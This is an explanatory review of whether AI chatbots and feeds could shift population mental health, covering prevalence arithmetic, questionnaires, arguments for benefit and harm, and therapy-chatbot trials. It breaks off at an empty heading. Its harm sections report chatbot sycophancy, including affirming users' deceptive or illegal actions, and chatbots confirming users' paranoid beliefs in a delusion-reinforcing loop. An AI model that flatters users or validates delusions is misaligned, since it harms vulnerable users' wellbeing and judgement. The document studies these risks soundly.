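# Whether AI could reshape population mental health: the arguments and the early evidence

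## What population mental health is and how AI reaches it

Population mental health is the distribution of mental illness, distress and well-being across a whole population, such as a country, an age group or the world. Epidemiologists, who study patterns of illness across populations, track how many people are ill, how severely, and whether the numbers are rising. Population mental health also includes people without a diagnosis. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Mental health* (2025) describes mental health as a continuum, with risks that range from individual factors, such as genes and emotional skills, to events that affect entire populations at once, such as economic downturns and disease outbreaks.

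After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, people began to ask seriously whether artificial intelligence (AI) is one of those wider influences. Ettman and Galea (2023), in *The Potential Influence of AI on Population Mental Health*, proposed that AI could affect a population through mental health care, social and economic conditions, and the policies that govern its use. Whether AI affects a population's mental health is a separate question from whether a chatbot helps or harms its user. A chatbot could help nearly everyone who uses it without changing national figures, because too few ill people use it. It could also seriously harm a few hundred people in a country of millions without noticeably changing national averages.

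### How a population's mental health changes

Prevalence is the share of people who have a condition at a given time. Incidence is the rate at which new cases arise. When rates are steady and a condition affects a small minority, prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by the average length of an episode. Suppose that in a city of 100,000 people, 5,000 become depressed each year and an episode lasts six months on average. About 2,500 people, or 2.5%, are then depressed on any given day. If better treatment cut the average episode to four months, prevalence would fall to about 1.7%, though just as many people would fall ill. If episodes still lasted six months but something in daily life raised new cases to 6,000 a year, prevalence would rise to 3%. AI could therefore change prevalence by preventing or causing illness, or by speeding or delaying recovery.

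Raw counts can mislead because populations grow and age. In *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023*, part of the Global Burden of Disease project, the GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators (2026) estimated that the number of people with a mental disorder rose by 95.5% over that period. Age-standardised prevalence, the rate with the mix of ages held fixed, rose by only 24.2%. Population growth and a changing age mix account for the rest of the increase.

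Rates can also stay almost flat for decades and then jump. Santomauro, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Service coverage for major depressive disorder*, report that the worldwide burden of major depression (low mood or loss of interest for most of the day, lasting at least two weeks) fell by 1.7% between 1990 and 2019, after adjusting for age. In 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, it was 17.6% higher than in 2019. That estimate comes from a statistical model that linked rises in depression to COVID-19 deaths and to reductions in people's movement, so it is less precise than the decimal point suggests.

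### Measuring symptoms

Having clinicians interview everyone would cost too much, so most surveys and trials rely on short questionnaires that people complete themselves. The usual choice for depression is the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9). Respondents rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) set thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20 for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. Researchers commonly treat a score of 10 or more as a probable case.

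To test the questionnaire, mental health professionals interviewed 580 patients without seeing their scores. Of the patients with major depression, 88% scored 10 or more (the test's sensitivity), and 88% of those without it scored below 10 (its specificity). Researchers later pooled data on about 44,500 people and found nearly the same accuracy against similar interviews, according to *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a study of sleep-clinic patients.

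Despite those percentages, most of the patients the test flagged did not have major depression. Of the 580 patients, 41 had major depression and 103 scored 10 or more, but only 36 of those 103 had the illness. That share, 35%, is the test's positive predictive value, the proportion of people flagged by a test who have the condition. It is low because people without major depression so outnumber people with it that a modest error rate among them produces more false alarms than true cases. Of the other 67 patients flagged, 34 had a milder depressive disorder.

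The GAD-7 is the equivalent questionnaire for anxiety. It has seven items with the same four answers, a range of 0 to 21, and thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 for mild, moderate and severe anxiety. In *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006) found that 23% of patients in American primary care clinics scored 10 or more, but only 29% of them had generalised anxiety disorder when a professional interviewed them. Part of the mismatch arises because the questionnaire covers two weeks, while the diagnosis requires six months of symptoms.

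If a quarter of teenagers "screen positive" in a survey, that does not mean a quarter are ill. Comparisons between groups or years can still be sound if the errors stay about the same size, but the errors may change, for instance if people become more willing to report symptoms.

Loneliness, though not an illness, is the outcome that studies of companion chatbots measure most directly. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), in guidance for survey designers, defines it as "a subjective, unwelcome feeling of lack or loss of companionship" and distinguishes it from social isolation, an objective lack of contact. The usual short measure is the Three-Item Loneliness Scale, which Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004), in *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*, shortened from a 20-item scale for telephone use. Interviewers ask how often a person lacks companionship, feels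 left out and feels isolated from others, and score each answer from 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often), for a total between 3 and 9.

This scale has no agreed cut-off, and ONS's *Measuring loneliness* (2018) recommends reporting averages instead. *Clinical relevance of loneliness in the treatment of depression* reports that researchers who use a cut-off most often count people as lonely if they score above 4 or above 6. Someone who feels left out and isolated "some of the time" is lonely by the lower threshold, while the higher one requires at least one answer of "often". Hughes and colleagues also found that no single objective marker of isolation, such as being unmarried, explained more than 5% of the variation in loneliness scores. A chatbot could in principle make people feel less lonely while their contact with other people shrank, and their scores would show only the improvement.

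Because these questionnaires have different ranges, researchers convert results into effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. By convention, 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. Among the 2,182 older Americans who first answered the three loneliness questions by telephone, one SD was 1.34 points, so an effect of 0.2 SD would be about a quarter of a point, equivalent to one person in four moving one answer by one step. Clinicians look for much larger changes in a patient. For example, a 5-point change on the PHQ-9 is one suggested mark of clinical relevance, according to *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*.

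AI's effect on a population's mental health depends on how many people it reaches as much as on how strongly it affects each of them. A change too small for any one person to notice can still matter across a country. Suppose symptom scores follow a bell curve and 10% of adults score above the cut-off. If everyone's score rose by 0.1 SD, the share above the cut-off would rise to about 11.9%, which is more than 900,000 extra people in a country of 50 million adults. By contrast, a treatment with an effect of 0.5 SD, which is respectable, moves the national average by only 0.01 SD if 2% of people receive it.

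### The scale of illness and of untreated need

The GBD 2023 collaborators estimated that 1.17 billion people, about one in seven, had a mental disorder in 2023, with a plausible range of 1.06 to 1.31 billion. The total covers 12 categories of disorder, including some, such as autism and intellectual disability, that chatbots are not expected to cause or cure. Anxiety disorders and major depression account for the largest shares of the burden, and AI's influence on them is also the easiest to imagine. Mental disorders caused 17.3% of all years lived with disability, more than any other group of illnesses, and their burden per person was highest at ages 15 to 19.

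Most of these people get little or no care. Santomauro and colleagues estimated that 9.1% of people with major depression worldwide received "minimally adequate treatment" in 2021. They define this as either a month of medication with four visits to a doctor, or eight visits to any professional for psychotherapy. The share was 27.0% in high-income countries, 2.0% in sub-Saharan Africa, and below 5% in 90 countries. The surveys covered only 31 countries, and a model estimated the rest, so the figure for any one poor country is rough. The definition is also lenient, since it counts eight visits whether or not they helped.

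Mental health staff and funding are short in much the same places. WHO's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025) reports a global median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people and says governments spend a median of 2% of their health budgets on mental health, unchanged since 2017. High-income countries spend up to $65 per person on mental health, while some low-income countries spend $0.04. Fewer than 10% of people with psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, with symptoms such as delusions or hallucinations) receive care in low-income countries, compared with more than half in richer ones.

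### How AI reaches people

Chatbots, programs that converse in text or speech, are the most visible channel. Older ones chose from prewritten replies. Current ones run on large language models, systems trained on vast amounts of text that compose a new reply each time. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built for any task, but many people also use them for emotional support. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, act as a friend or partner. Therapy chatbots, such as Ash, which Slingshot AI launched in August 2025, use elements of psychotherapy to reduce symptoms. In *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026) think that well-designed chatbots could help close the treatment gap, but fear that users will over-rely on them, partly because of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.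 A related worry is displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with other people or professional care.

Recommendation systems choose and order what a user sees next, as in the feeds of TikTok or Instagram. They predict from a person's past viewing which item will hold their attention, and put that item on top. People can use these systems for years without thinking of them as AI. A feed can increase or reduce how much distressing material someone sees, and it can take time from sleep or friends. Ettman and Galea also raise the concern that curated information may increase polarisation and weaken the social ties that protect mental health.

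Screening means testing people who have not asked for a diagnosis to find those likely to be ill or at risk. Clinics already do this with the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. AI extends screening to material that people and institutions produce anyway, such as the free-text notes in health records. Ettman and Galea hope that finding risk earlier would let services step in before an illness becomes severe, but they also warn that biased tools could misjudge some groups of patients. Any benefit depends on the care people receive after they are flagged. Screening also complicates the statistics, because finding more cases raises the number of recorded diagnoses even if no more people are ill.

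AI can affect mental health indirectly through work and income, even among people who never use a chatbot. Jobs and savings protect mental health, and the harm associated with unemployment can last for years after the job loss. Ettman and Galea argue that if AI replaces some kinds of work, the distress will fall hardest on people with the fewest assets, which would widen existing gaps in mental health. They also say AI might have the opposite effect by opening up new businesses and giving people access to capital they could not get before.

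### What each kind of study can establish

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to use a technology or not. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the assignment. The result also depends on what the comparison group gets. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, distinguish passive controls, such as a waiting list whose members get nothing until the trial ends, from active controls, who get something else, such as a self-help book or routine care. It is easier to show a benefit over a waiting list. In another kind of trial, a deactivation experiment, researchers pick existing users at random to stop for a while. Trials usually last weeks and enrol volunteers, and they struggle to detect effects that pass between people, such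 as the effect on a teenager who never uses a companion chatbot but whose friends all do.

In an observational study, researchers record what people already do and how they fare. Such studies can be large and long, and can describe a real population. Suppose one finds that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than other people. The chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought out the chatbot, which is called reverse causation. Or a third factor, such as bereavement or job loss, may have left people both lonely and with more free time, which is called confounding. Researchers can adjust only for the confounders they have measured. Following the same people over time helps with reverse causation because it shows whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Some studies use a natural experiment, in which an outside event, such as a staggered launch, gives some people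 a technology earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their health.

A case report is a clinician's detailed account of one or a few patients. It can show that something happens, often long before a survey could detect it, and it can suggest how. Reports of AI-associated psychosis, a descriptive label for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use, are case reports. Case reports cannot show how common an event is, and they seldom establish its cause, because many coincidences occur among a large number of users. If one person in 10,000 develops an illness each year, about 10,000 of 100 million chatbot users will develop it in a year even if chatbots have no effect on it.

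## The arguments that AI will improve, worsen or barely change mental health

Ettman and Galea named three routes by which AI could influence a population's mental health: care, social and economic conditions, and policy. They saw ways for AI to help and to harm along each route, and did not predict the overall direction. Most arguments since 2023 develop one of those possibilities. Policy mostly works by shaping the other two routes, which affect people directly. Ettman and Galea asked, for instance, whether the law protects what people confide to an app. HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical records, does not cover many health apps that collect the same kind of information. They also wanted chatbots to have guardrails that direct users who ask about self-harm to treatment.

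Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* that current AI rules cover safety and transparency but offer no coordinated response to the psychological risks of heavy use. They report that in March 2026 the World Health Organization called the use of generative AI for emotional support, especially by young people, a public mental health concern, because companies neither design nor test these tools for mental health. Several of the arguments for harm are about how companies currently build chatbots, and different rules could weaken those arguments.

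### Arguments for improvement

The most common argument that AI will improve mental health is that it could narrow the treatment gap. Fewer than one in ten people with major depression worldwide get even minimally adequate treatment. A chatbot costs little for each extra user, is available at any hour and does not depend on a supply of trained therapists. If it reaches people whom clinics do not and shortens their episodes, prevalence will fall. Ettman and Galea also imagine AI as a "front line" that directs people to nearby services.

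Rich countries have already expanded ordinary mental health care, with disappointing results. Ormel and Emmelkamp (2023), in *More Treatment, but Not Less Anxiety and Mood Disorders*, point out that treatment rates and spending in Western countries rose substantially after the early 1980s, but about 10% of adults still had a mood or anxiety disorder, the same share as in the 1970s. By contrast, wider use of statins lowered average cholesterol, and better treatment of high blood pressure reduced heart attacks and strokes.

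Ormel and Emmelkamp weigh seven explanations for this "treatment-prevalence paradox". They doubt that a growing readiness to report symptoms has hidden a real fall in prevalence, because the surveys used structured interviews and trained interviewers. They also doubt that a rise in new cases cancelled out the benefit of treatment, though the data on new cases are thin and stop around 2011. They think it more likely that treatment works less well than clinical guidelines suggest. A 2022 review that excluded trials with waiting-list controls found an average effect of 0.34 SD for psychotherapy and 0.36 SD for medication. In ordinary clinics, 32% of patients recover, compared with 40% to 74% in pooled trials. About a fifth of patients who respond to psychotherapy relapse within a year, as do about a third of those who respond to medication.

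A comparison of 29 wealthy countries gives similar evidence. Mulder and Jorm (2023), in *The impact of antidepressants and human development measures*, found that sadness, worry and unhappiness were no less common in countries that used more antidepressants, but were less common where income, education and life expectancy were higher. The comparison cannot rule out that unhappier countries prescribe more antidepressants.

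This history is weaker evidence against chatbots if they differ from the care that expanded. Much of that care was poor. Ormel and Emmelkamp cite surveys in ten high-income countries in which only 35% of people with a severe disorder who used services received minimally adequate treatment. A chatbot that follows a proven method in every session might do better than a rushed clinic. The paradox also comes from Western countries, so it is weak evidence about places where hardly anyone gets care. On the other hand, Ormel and Emmelkamp suspect that poor treatment can discourage people from helping themselves, such as by exercising or tackling a stressful situation. They have no solid evidence for this, but a chatbot that soothes people without asking anything of them would carry the same risk.

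Even a good chatbot would need wide uptake to lower prevalence much. If 10% of adults are ill, a quarter of them use a therapy chatbot, and one in eight of those users recovers because of it, prevalence falls to about 9.7%. A study could confirm the care-gap argument only if it found shorter episodes among people who had no other care, and the gain lasted at least a year. Lower symptom scores among volunteers after eight weeks would support only part of the argument.

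Chatbots might also help because people can talk to them without shame. Many people hide symptoms from doctors, employers and relatives because they fear judgement. If they are willing to tell a chatbot, they may admit to a problem earlier, and earlier treatment may stop it from getting worse. This depends on whether the disclosure leads to treatment. *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* (Torous and Cipriani, 2025) mentions a company that built an AI model specifically for therapy and whose terms bar people in crisis from using it. It adds that as of August 2025 no chatbot maker accepted medical or legal responsibility for treating patients with a mental illness. People who learn that an app has shared a confession may also become more guarded than before. If the argument is right, people who confide in a chatbot should go on to see a professional sooner than similar people who do not. If they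 see one later or never, the chatbot is replacing professional care.

Earlier detection is the third hope, but Ettman and Galea themselves report that a complex model for predicting suicide risk from health records did no better than simpler ones. Where staff are scarce, identifying more patients may only lengthen the wait for care. Researchers could best test the benefit by giving the tool to randomly chosen clinics and then counting severe episodes rather than new diagnoses.

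### Arguments for harm

Sherry Turkle, an MIT scholar who has long studied how people relate to computers, makes the displacement argument in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, a collection of experts' answers to questions about the field. Turkle accepts that people feel less lonely after talking to a machine, but objects that therapists aim to build an inner capacity for relationships, which people develop only by making themselves vulnerable to others. A chatbot provides company without that risk. On this argument, people who find company difficult will choose the chatbot more and more often, and the ties that protect their mental health will weaken.

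The effect could be strongest in people with social anxiety. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) expect such people to prefer an AI partner that cannot reject them. They would then miss the ordinary encounters that might teach them that rejection is rarer than they fear. Turkle also describes displacement on a larger scale. When her colleagues say that clinics need AI because there are no people for the jobs, she replies that the money now going into AI could train those people and rebuild community spaces.

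In the same collection, Alison Darcy, the psychologist who founded Woebot, an early therapy chatbot that closed in 2025, distinguishes therapy chatbots from companion apps. A therapy chatbot builds a bond with its user because people who feel understood are more willing to do demanding exercises. In a companion app, Darcy writes, "the relationship is the product". On this view, displacement is a danger of companion apps, and treating them as the same as therapy chatbots may scare people away from tools that work. Darcy has an obvious interest in the matter, but the distinction is sound. It is harder to apply to general-purpose assistants, because people use the same program to make spreadsheets and to seek comfort after a breakup.

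Displacement can also happen only to people who have company to lose. A widower who sees nobody from one week to the next loses none by talking to a chatbot. Loneliness scores alone cannot show whether chatbots displace human company. Researchers would have to record how much time people spend with others before and after they start using a chatbot, and check whether that time recovers when they stop.

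Another worry is that chatbots tell users what they want to hear. Companies train them partly by asking people to rate replies and then adjusting the model to make highly rated replies more likely, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dohnány and colleagues argue that raters, like everyone else, enjoy agreement and prefer information that fits what they already believe, so the model learns to agree. They call this problem proxy failure, because the ratings are used as a measure of what is good for the user but also reward agreement that isn't.

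Hopkins and colleagues cite a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. The affirming replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel, yet people preferred and trusted them, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep them. If quarrels go unrepaired in millions of households, the harm to mental health could be considerable, but it is still a guess that a single exchange leads to lasting distress.

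Companies can measure sycophancy and train against it, and Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that leading developers have begun to, though unevenly and with limited openness. The effect on depression is hard to predict because sycophancy includes both agreement and flattery. Many depressed people believe that they are worthless, so a chatbot that agreed with them would do harm, while one that flattered them might do some good. Researchers could test the effects directly by randomly assigning people to a more or a less agreeable version of the same chatbot for several months, then comparing their symptoms, conflicts and dependence on it.

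The worry about engagement is that if companies earn more when people talk for longer, and lonely or distressed people talk longest, companies profit from the users most at risk. Darcy makes this case against companion apps and adds that they escape scrutiny. Loneliness is not a diagnosable disorder, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does not oversee apps that promise to relieve it. Long use is not harmful in itself, however, and not every company gains from it, since one that charges a flat monthly fee bears the cost of every extra message. If incentives drive the harm, it should be worse in products that earn by the hour or through advertising than in flat-fee products.

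The most alarming argument concerns delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite the evidence. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, raised it in an editorial in August 2023. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) summarises his reasoning that conversations with a chatbot seem real but few users understand how the technology works, which leaves room for paranoid explanations in people prone to psychosis. The idea rested on little more than his own experiments with ChatGPT and sounded speculative at the time, as Dolan (2025) recalls in *ChatGPT psychosis?*. Østergaard returned to it two years later, after journalists had reported cases. He now attributes much of the problem to sycophancy. People developing a delusion need someone to guide them back to reality, he says in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need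 for research on AI chatbots*, but a chatbot tends to confirm whatever they tell it.

Dohnány and colleagues describe the mechanism as a loop. Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him and tells a chatbot, which agrees fluently and confidently. He takes this as independent confirmation and repeats his suspicion more firmly. The chatbot bases its next reply on the whole conversation, so the reply leans further towards his view. Dohnány and colleagues compare this to *folie à deux*, a condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Augustin and colleagues add that a friend would eventually tire or object, whereas a chatbot will continue indefinitely and can work details of the user's life into the story. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, note that the sequence often begins with ordinary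 use for work or study and moves to personal subjects, and that isolation and lost sleep make it worse.

To test whether such a loop can arise, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each about a worrying event at work. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. However, the researchers had told the chatbot to adopt one of six characters, some of which encouraged paranoia. The simulation shows that a model can adapt to a paranoid partner in unhelpful ways, but because no human took part, it doesn't show whether a person's beliefs would change too.

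Østergaard says he is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but that his opinion is "quite uninteresting" until someone tests it. He proposes that clinicians publish detailed case reports, and that researchers interview patients and run experiments to measure how talking to chatbots affects volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity. He also stresses that outcomes as severe as those in the worst press reports are very rare. So even if chatbots can cause delusions, the effect on a whole population could be small.

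AI could also harm mental health through job losses, which Ettman and Galea expect to hit people with the fewest assets hardest. They draw on cumulative inequality theory, which holds that early disadvantages compound over a lifetime. The gap between rich and poor could also widen, even as average mental health improves, if people with money keep their therapists while public services switch to chatbots.

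By the same reasoning, AI could improve mental health if it makes a country richer and the gains spread widely. Mulder and Jorm's comparison suggests that income and education may matter more to a country's mood than antidepressants do, so AI could do more good through wages than through therapy. Unlike most of the other arguments, this one predicts changes in people who have never used a chatbot. Distress should rise first in the occupations that AI replaces and in the towns that depend on them, and studies that compare only users with non-users will miss it. Studies should also report results by income, because a national average can hide a widening gap between rich and poor.

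### Arguments for little change

AI may also have little effect on mental health, as earlier digital tools did. Torous and Cipriani describe a large health system that offered mental health apps to more than a third of a million patients, but few clinicians adopted the apps and few patients kept using them. Tools that people soon abandon can hardly change a country's mental health. Chatbots, however, have spread far more widely, without anyone having to prescribe them. According to Hopkins and colleagues, OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. That figure does not show how many users are ill or how long they keep using it for any one problem, and studies of chatbots need to measure both.

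Benefits and harms may also fade. A new AI companion is exciting for a month, and a person who feels better after talking to one may soon return to their usual mood. Torous and Cipriani raise the possibility that some people benefit from talking to any chatbot, whether or not it offers therapy. They would be impressed even by a therapy chatbot that proved no better than a "digital placebo", such as a chatbot that discusses the weather. However, relapse is common partly because treatment stops, and Ormel and Emmelkamp report that patients who stay on antidepressants have half the risk of relapse in the first year. A chatbot can remain available long after a course of therapy would have ended. Follow-ups at six and twelve months would show whether this continued access helps, and whether any harm grows or wears off.

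A third argument is that chatbots will barely change mental health if they mostly replace other media that did the same job. An hour with a companion chatbot may replace an hour of television, and a question about symptoms may replace a web search. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that even people in the early stages of psychosis often used to turn to search engines to make sense of strange perceptions. But chatbots may work differently from the media they replace. Augustin and colleagues place technologies on a scale of personalisation. A website shows every visitor the same text, a social media feed selects existing items for each user, and a chatbot writes new material in response to what one person has just said. Time-use diaries would show what chatbots replace, and an experiment could compare an hour with a chatbot to an hour of whatever it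 replaced.

Finally, the people who come to harm may have been ill already. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that people with psychosis have built the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century, so a delusion about a chatbot may be a long-known illness with new content. Torous and Cipriani think it likely that many of the chatbot users in the press reports already had a raised risk of psychosis. Olisaeloka and colleagues, who defend the feedback loop, accept that illness may instead drive people to intensive use. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), who treated one of the patients, also consider it unclear how many of the reported cases were new illness.

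A chatbot can harm someone who was already ill by making the illness worse. Augustin and colleagues borrow the term "amplifier" for a chatbot that worsens existing symptoms and "catalyst" for one that sets off symptoms in someone who was healthy. The two effects would show up differently in hospital records. If chatbots act as catalysts, more people will have a first episode of psychosis. If they act only as amplifiers, relapses will become more frequent or more severe, but first episodes will not. If they merely supply new content for delusions, neither rate will change, although more patients will talk about AI.

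### Small effects on many people and severe effects on a few

The standard way of thinking about population-level change comes from the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, whose *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) separates the question of why one person falls ill and another does not from the question of why a population has the rate of illness it has. If everyone in a country is exposed to a cause to the same degree, a study that compares sick people with healthy people there cannot detect that cause. It will find only what makes some people more susceptible. For example, if every teenager in a country spent two hours a day on the same kind of feed and this made all of them a little more anxious, researchers who compared anxious teenagers with calm ones might find differences in family history or sleep, and they would conclude that the feed did not matter.

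Rose also showed why small effects deserve attention. His best-known principle, which *Distribution of Major Health Risks* applies to heart disease and stroke, is that many people exposed to a small risk can produce more cases than a few people exposed to a large one. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and 10% of people are above the cut-off for probable illness. If everyone's score worsens by 0.1 SD, the cut-off goes from 1.28 to 1.18 SD above the average, and the share above it rises to about 11.9%. The number of cases grows by nearly a fifth, from a change half the size that researchers conventionally call small. The proportional increase is greater for severe illness. If only 1% of people are above the cut-off, the same shift raises the share to 1.3%.

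AI will not affect everyone. If only 30% of people worsened by 0.1 SD, and they started out like everyone else, 11.9% of them would then be above the cut-off, compared with 10% of the other 70%. The overall share would be 0.3 × 11.87 + 0.7 × 10, or 10.56%. That rise of 0.56 points amounts to 280,000 people in a country of 50 million adults, and it is larger than the 0.3-point fall in the earlier example, in which a therapy chatbot reached a quarter of all ill adults. A harm too slight for any user to notice might therefore outweigh a treatment that clearly works. By the same arithmetic, if everyone's score improved by 0.1 SD, the share above the cut-off would drop to about 8.4%.

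These illustrations depend on assumptions that may fail. Scores on questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 do not form a bell curve, because many people score close to zero. Nor does a whole population always shift together. Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, doubted that Rose's approach was the best one for obesity, where the curve had changed shape. If AI worsens symptoms mainly in people who are already above the cut-off, prevalence will stay the same. Small effects may also disappear with time. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* argues that anyone who claims that small effects add up must supply evidence, since people may get used to the cause.

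Rare severe harm, by contrast, would barely change national averages. Suppose that in a country of 50 million adults, one in 10,000 deteriorates by 3 SD, enough to take a person of average health into serious illness. Many of these 5,000 people may lose jobs or relationships, yet the national average would move by only 0.0003 SD, and the share of adults above the cut-off would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points. Surveys of symptoms would not detect the change. Hospital admission records might, if the illness is uncommon. If one adult in 10,000 normally develops it each year, the extra 5,000 cases would double the number of new patients.

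## Randomised trials of therapy chatbots

The hope that AI will narrow the treatment gap assumes that chatbots can relieve symptoms, which researchers have tested in randomised trials for about a decade. In *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, Sohn, Ha and colleagues found 39 trials up to October 2025 that compared a chatbot with an alternative and measured depression or anxiety. People who get a chatbot usually report somewhat less depression a few weeks later than people who get nothing. The difference is smaller, and sometimes absent, when the comparison group also gets something to use.

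### How a therapy chatbot works

Most therapy chatbots deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question distorted thoughts and take up activities that lift their mood. CBT suits software because much of it consists of exercises with fixed steps that a patient can do alone.

The early therapy chatbots, such as Woebot, were scripted. Clinicians wrote every message in advance and arranged them in branches, and the software chose which branch to follow. If a student typed "I'm going to fail all my exams", the program would class this as an anxious prediction and send a message written for such cases, perhaps asking what evidence the student had. A scripted chatbot cannot make up bad advice, though it may send the wrong message. It also soon repeats itself and responds poorly to anything its writers did not foresee.

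A generative chatbot composes each reply with a large language model, so its developers have to steer it indirectly. One method is prompting, which means giving the model written instructions before the conversation begins. ChatMind, an app that offers solution-focused therapy (short conversations about a goal and the next small step towards it), relies on prompting. Another method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A team at Dartmouth College in the United States built the chatbot Therabot by fine-tuning a model on dialogues that experts had written to show good therapy.

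Developers usually add safeguards around the model. ChatMind detects crisis language and directs users to national helplines. The company behind Mindsurf, a Mexican app, restricts its chatbot to mental health topics and has professionals review a sample of anonymised conversations. Many apps also include a mood diary, reminders and recorded exercises. A trial of such an app tests the whole package, so a good result does not show that the conversations caused the improvement.

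Few researchers have tried to isolate AI's contribution. In Japan, So et al. (2026) compared an online CBT course with the same kind of course plus AI functions. People with the AI functions were more likely to take part each week, but their depression scores were no better at seven weeks or three months. Woebot's maker also tried a generative version, and Campellone et al. (2025) report that, with guardrails, it preserved users' experience of the app and their relationship with the chatbot. Neither result suggests that better conversation automatically improves health.

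### Trials that compared a chatbot with little or nothing

One of the first trials tested the chatbot Woebot. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 through a university's social media site. They gave 34 of them Woebot for two weeks and directed the others to an e-book about depression. Depression scores fell in the Woebot group but not in the e-book group, while anxiety fell in both. About one in six participants dropped out during the two weeks. Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot, and similar company ties recur in later trials.

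Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published the best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 210 adults who had marked symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or who were at high risk of an eating disorder. The chatbot, Therabot, was used by 106 of them for four weeks, and the other 104 went on a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Four weeks after the treatment period, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and eating concerns also improved more with Therabot. Participants used it for about six hours and sent some 260 messages each, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, which would be hard for a company with millions of users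 to do.

People on the Therabot waiting list improved roughly half as much as people who had the chatbot. Many people join a study when they feel at their worst and would have felt better a month later anyway. Without a comparison group, that recovery can be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 American adults who used a model that Slingshot AI had trained for mental health. Depression scores fell by 0.93 SD in ten weeks, but the study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much they would have fallen without the chatbot. The figure measures change in the same people over time, so it cannot be compared with the differences between groups that randomised trials report. Hull and colleagues also classed 57% of participants as not responding.

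A much larger trial took place in Mexico in 2025. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, used Facebook and Instagram ads to recruit women aged 18 to 50 with at least mild distress, excluding those with graduate education or high incomes. They gave half of the 1,964 participants immediate free access to Mindsurf and made the other half wait six months. Mindsurf combines a CBT chatbot with a mood diary and guided exercises.

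Women with the app scored about 0.30 SD better on an index of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being after one and two months, and 0.25 SD better after six. Across the three surveys, 50% of them had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the women who were waiting for the app. Those with the app also slept about ten minutes longer a night and missed slightly less work. The final survey reached 82% of participants, with no sign that dropout differed between the groups. Angelucci and colleagues, who have no financial ties to the company, had asked economists and mental health experts to forecast the results. The forecasters expected an effect of about 0.12 SD after two months, less than half of what the trial found.

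This trial is the strongest single piece of evidence that a therapy chatbot can help people outside a clinic. But the comparison group had nothing to use, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from CBT rather than from attention and hope.

Some developers aim instead at people who are mostly well. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as writing down three good things or paying someone a compliment. They assigned 486 undergraduates on three American campuses to the app or a waiting list for six weeks. At the end, the app group reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 SD. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, slightly faster with the app. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change.

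By Geoffrey Rose's reasoning, small gains among many healthy people could prevent a good deal of illness, but the Flourish trial does not yet support this. The results that favoured the app were barely statistically significant, and with about a dozen outcomes, one could easily be significant by chance. Two of the researchers work for the company and a third holds shares in it. Six weeks is also too short to tell whether students who feel a little better now are less likely to become depressed next year.

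### Trials that compared a chatbot with another treatment

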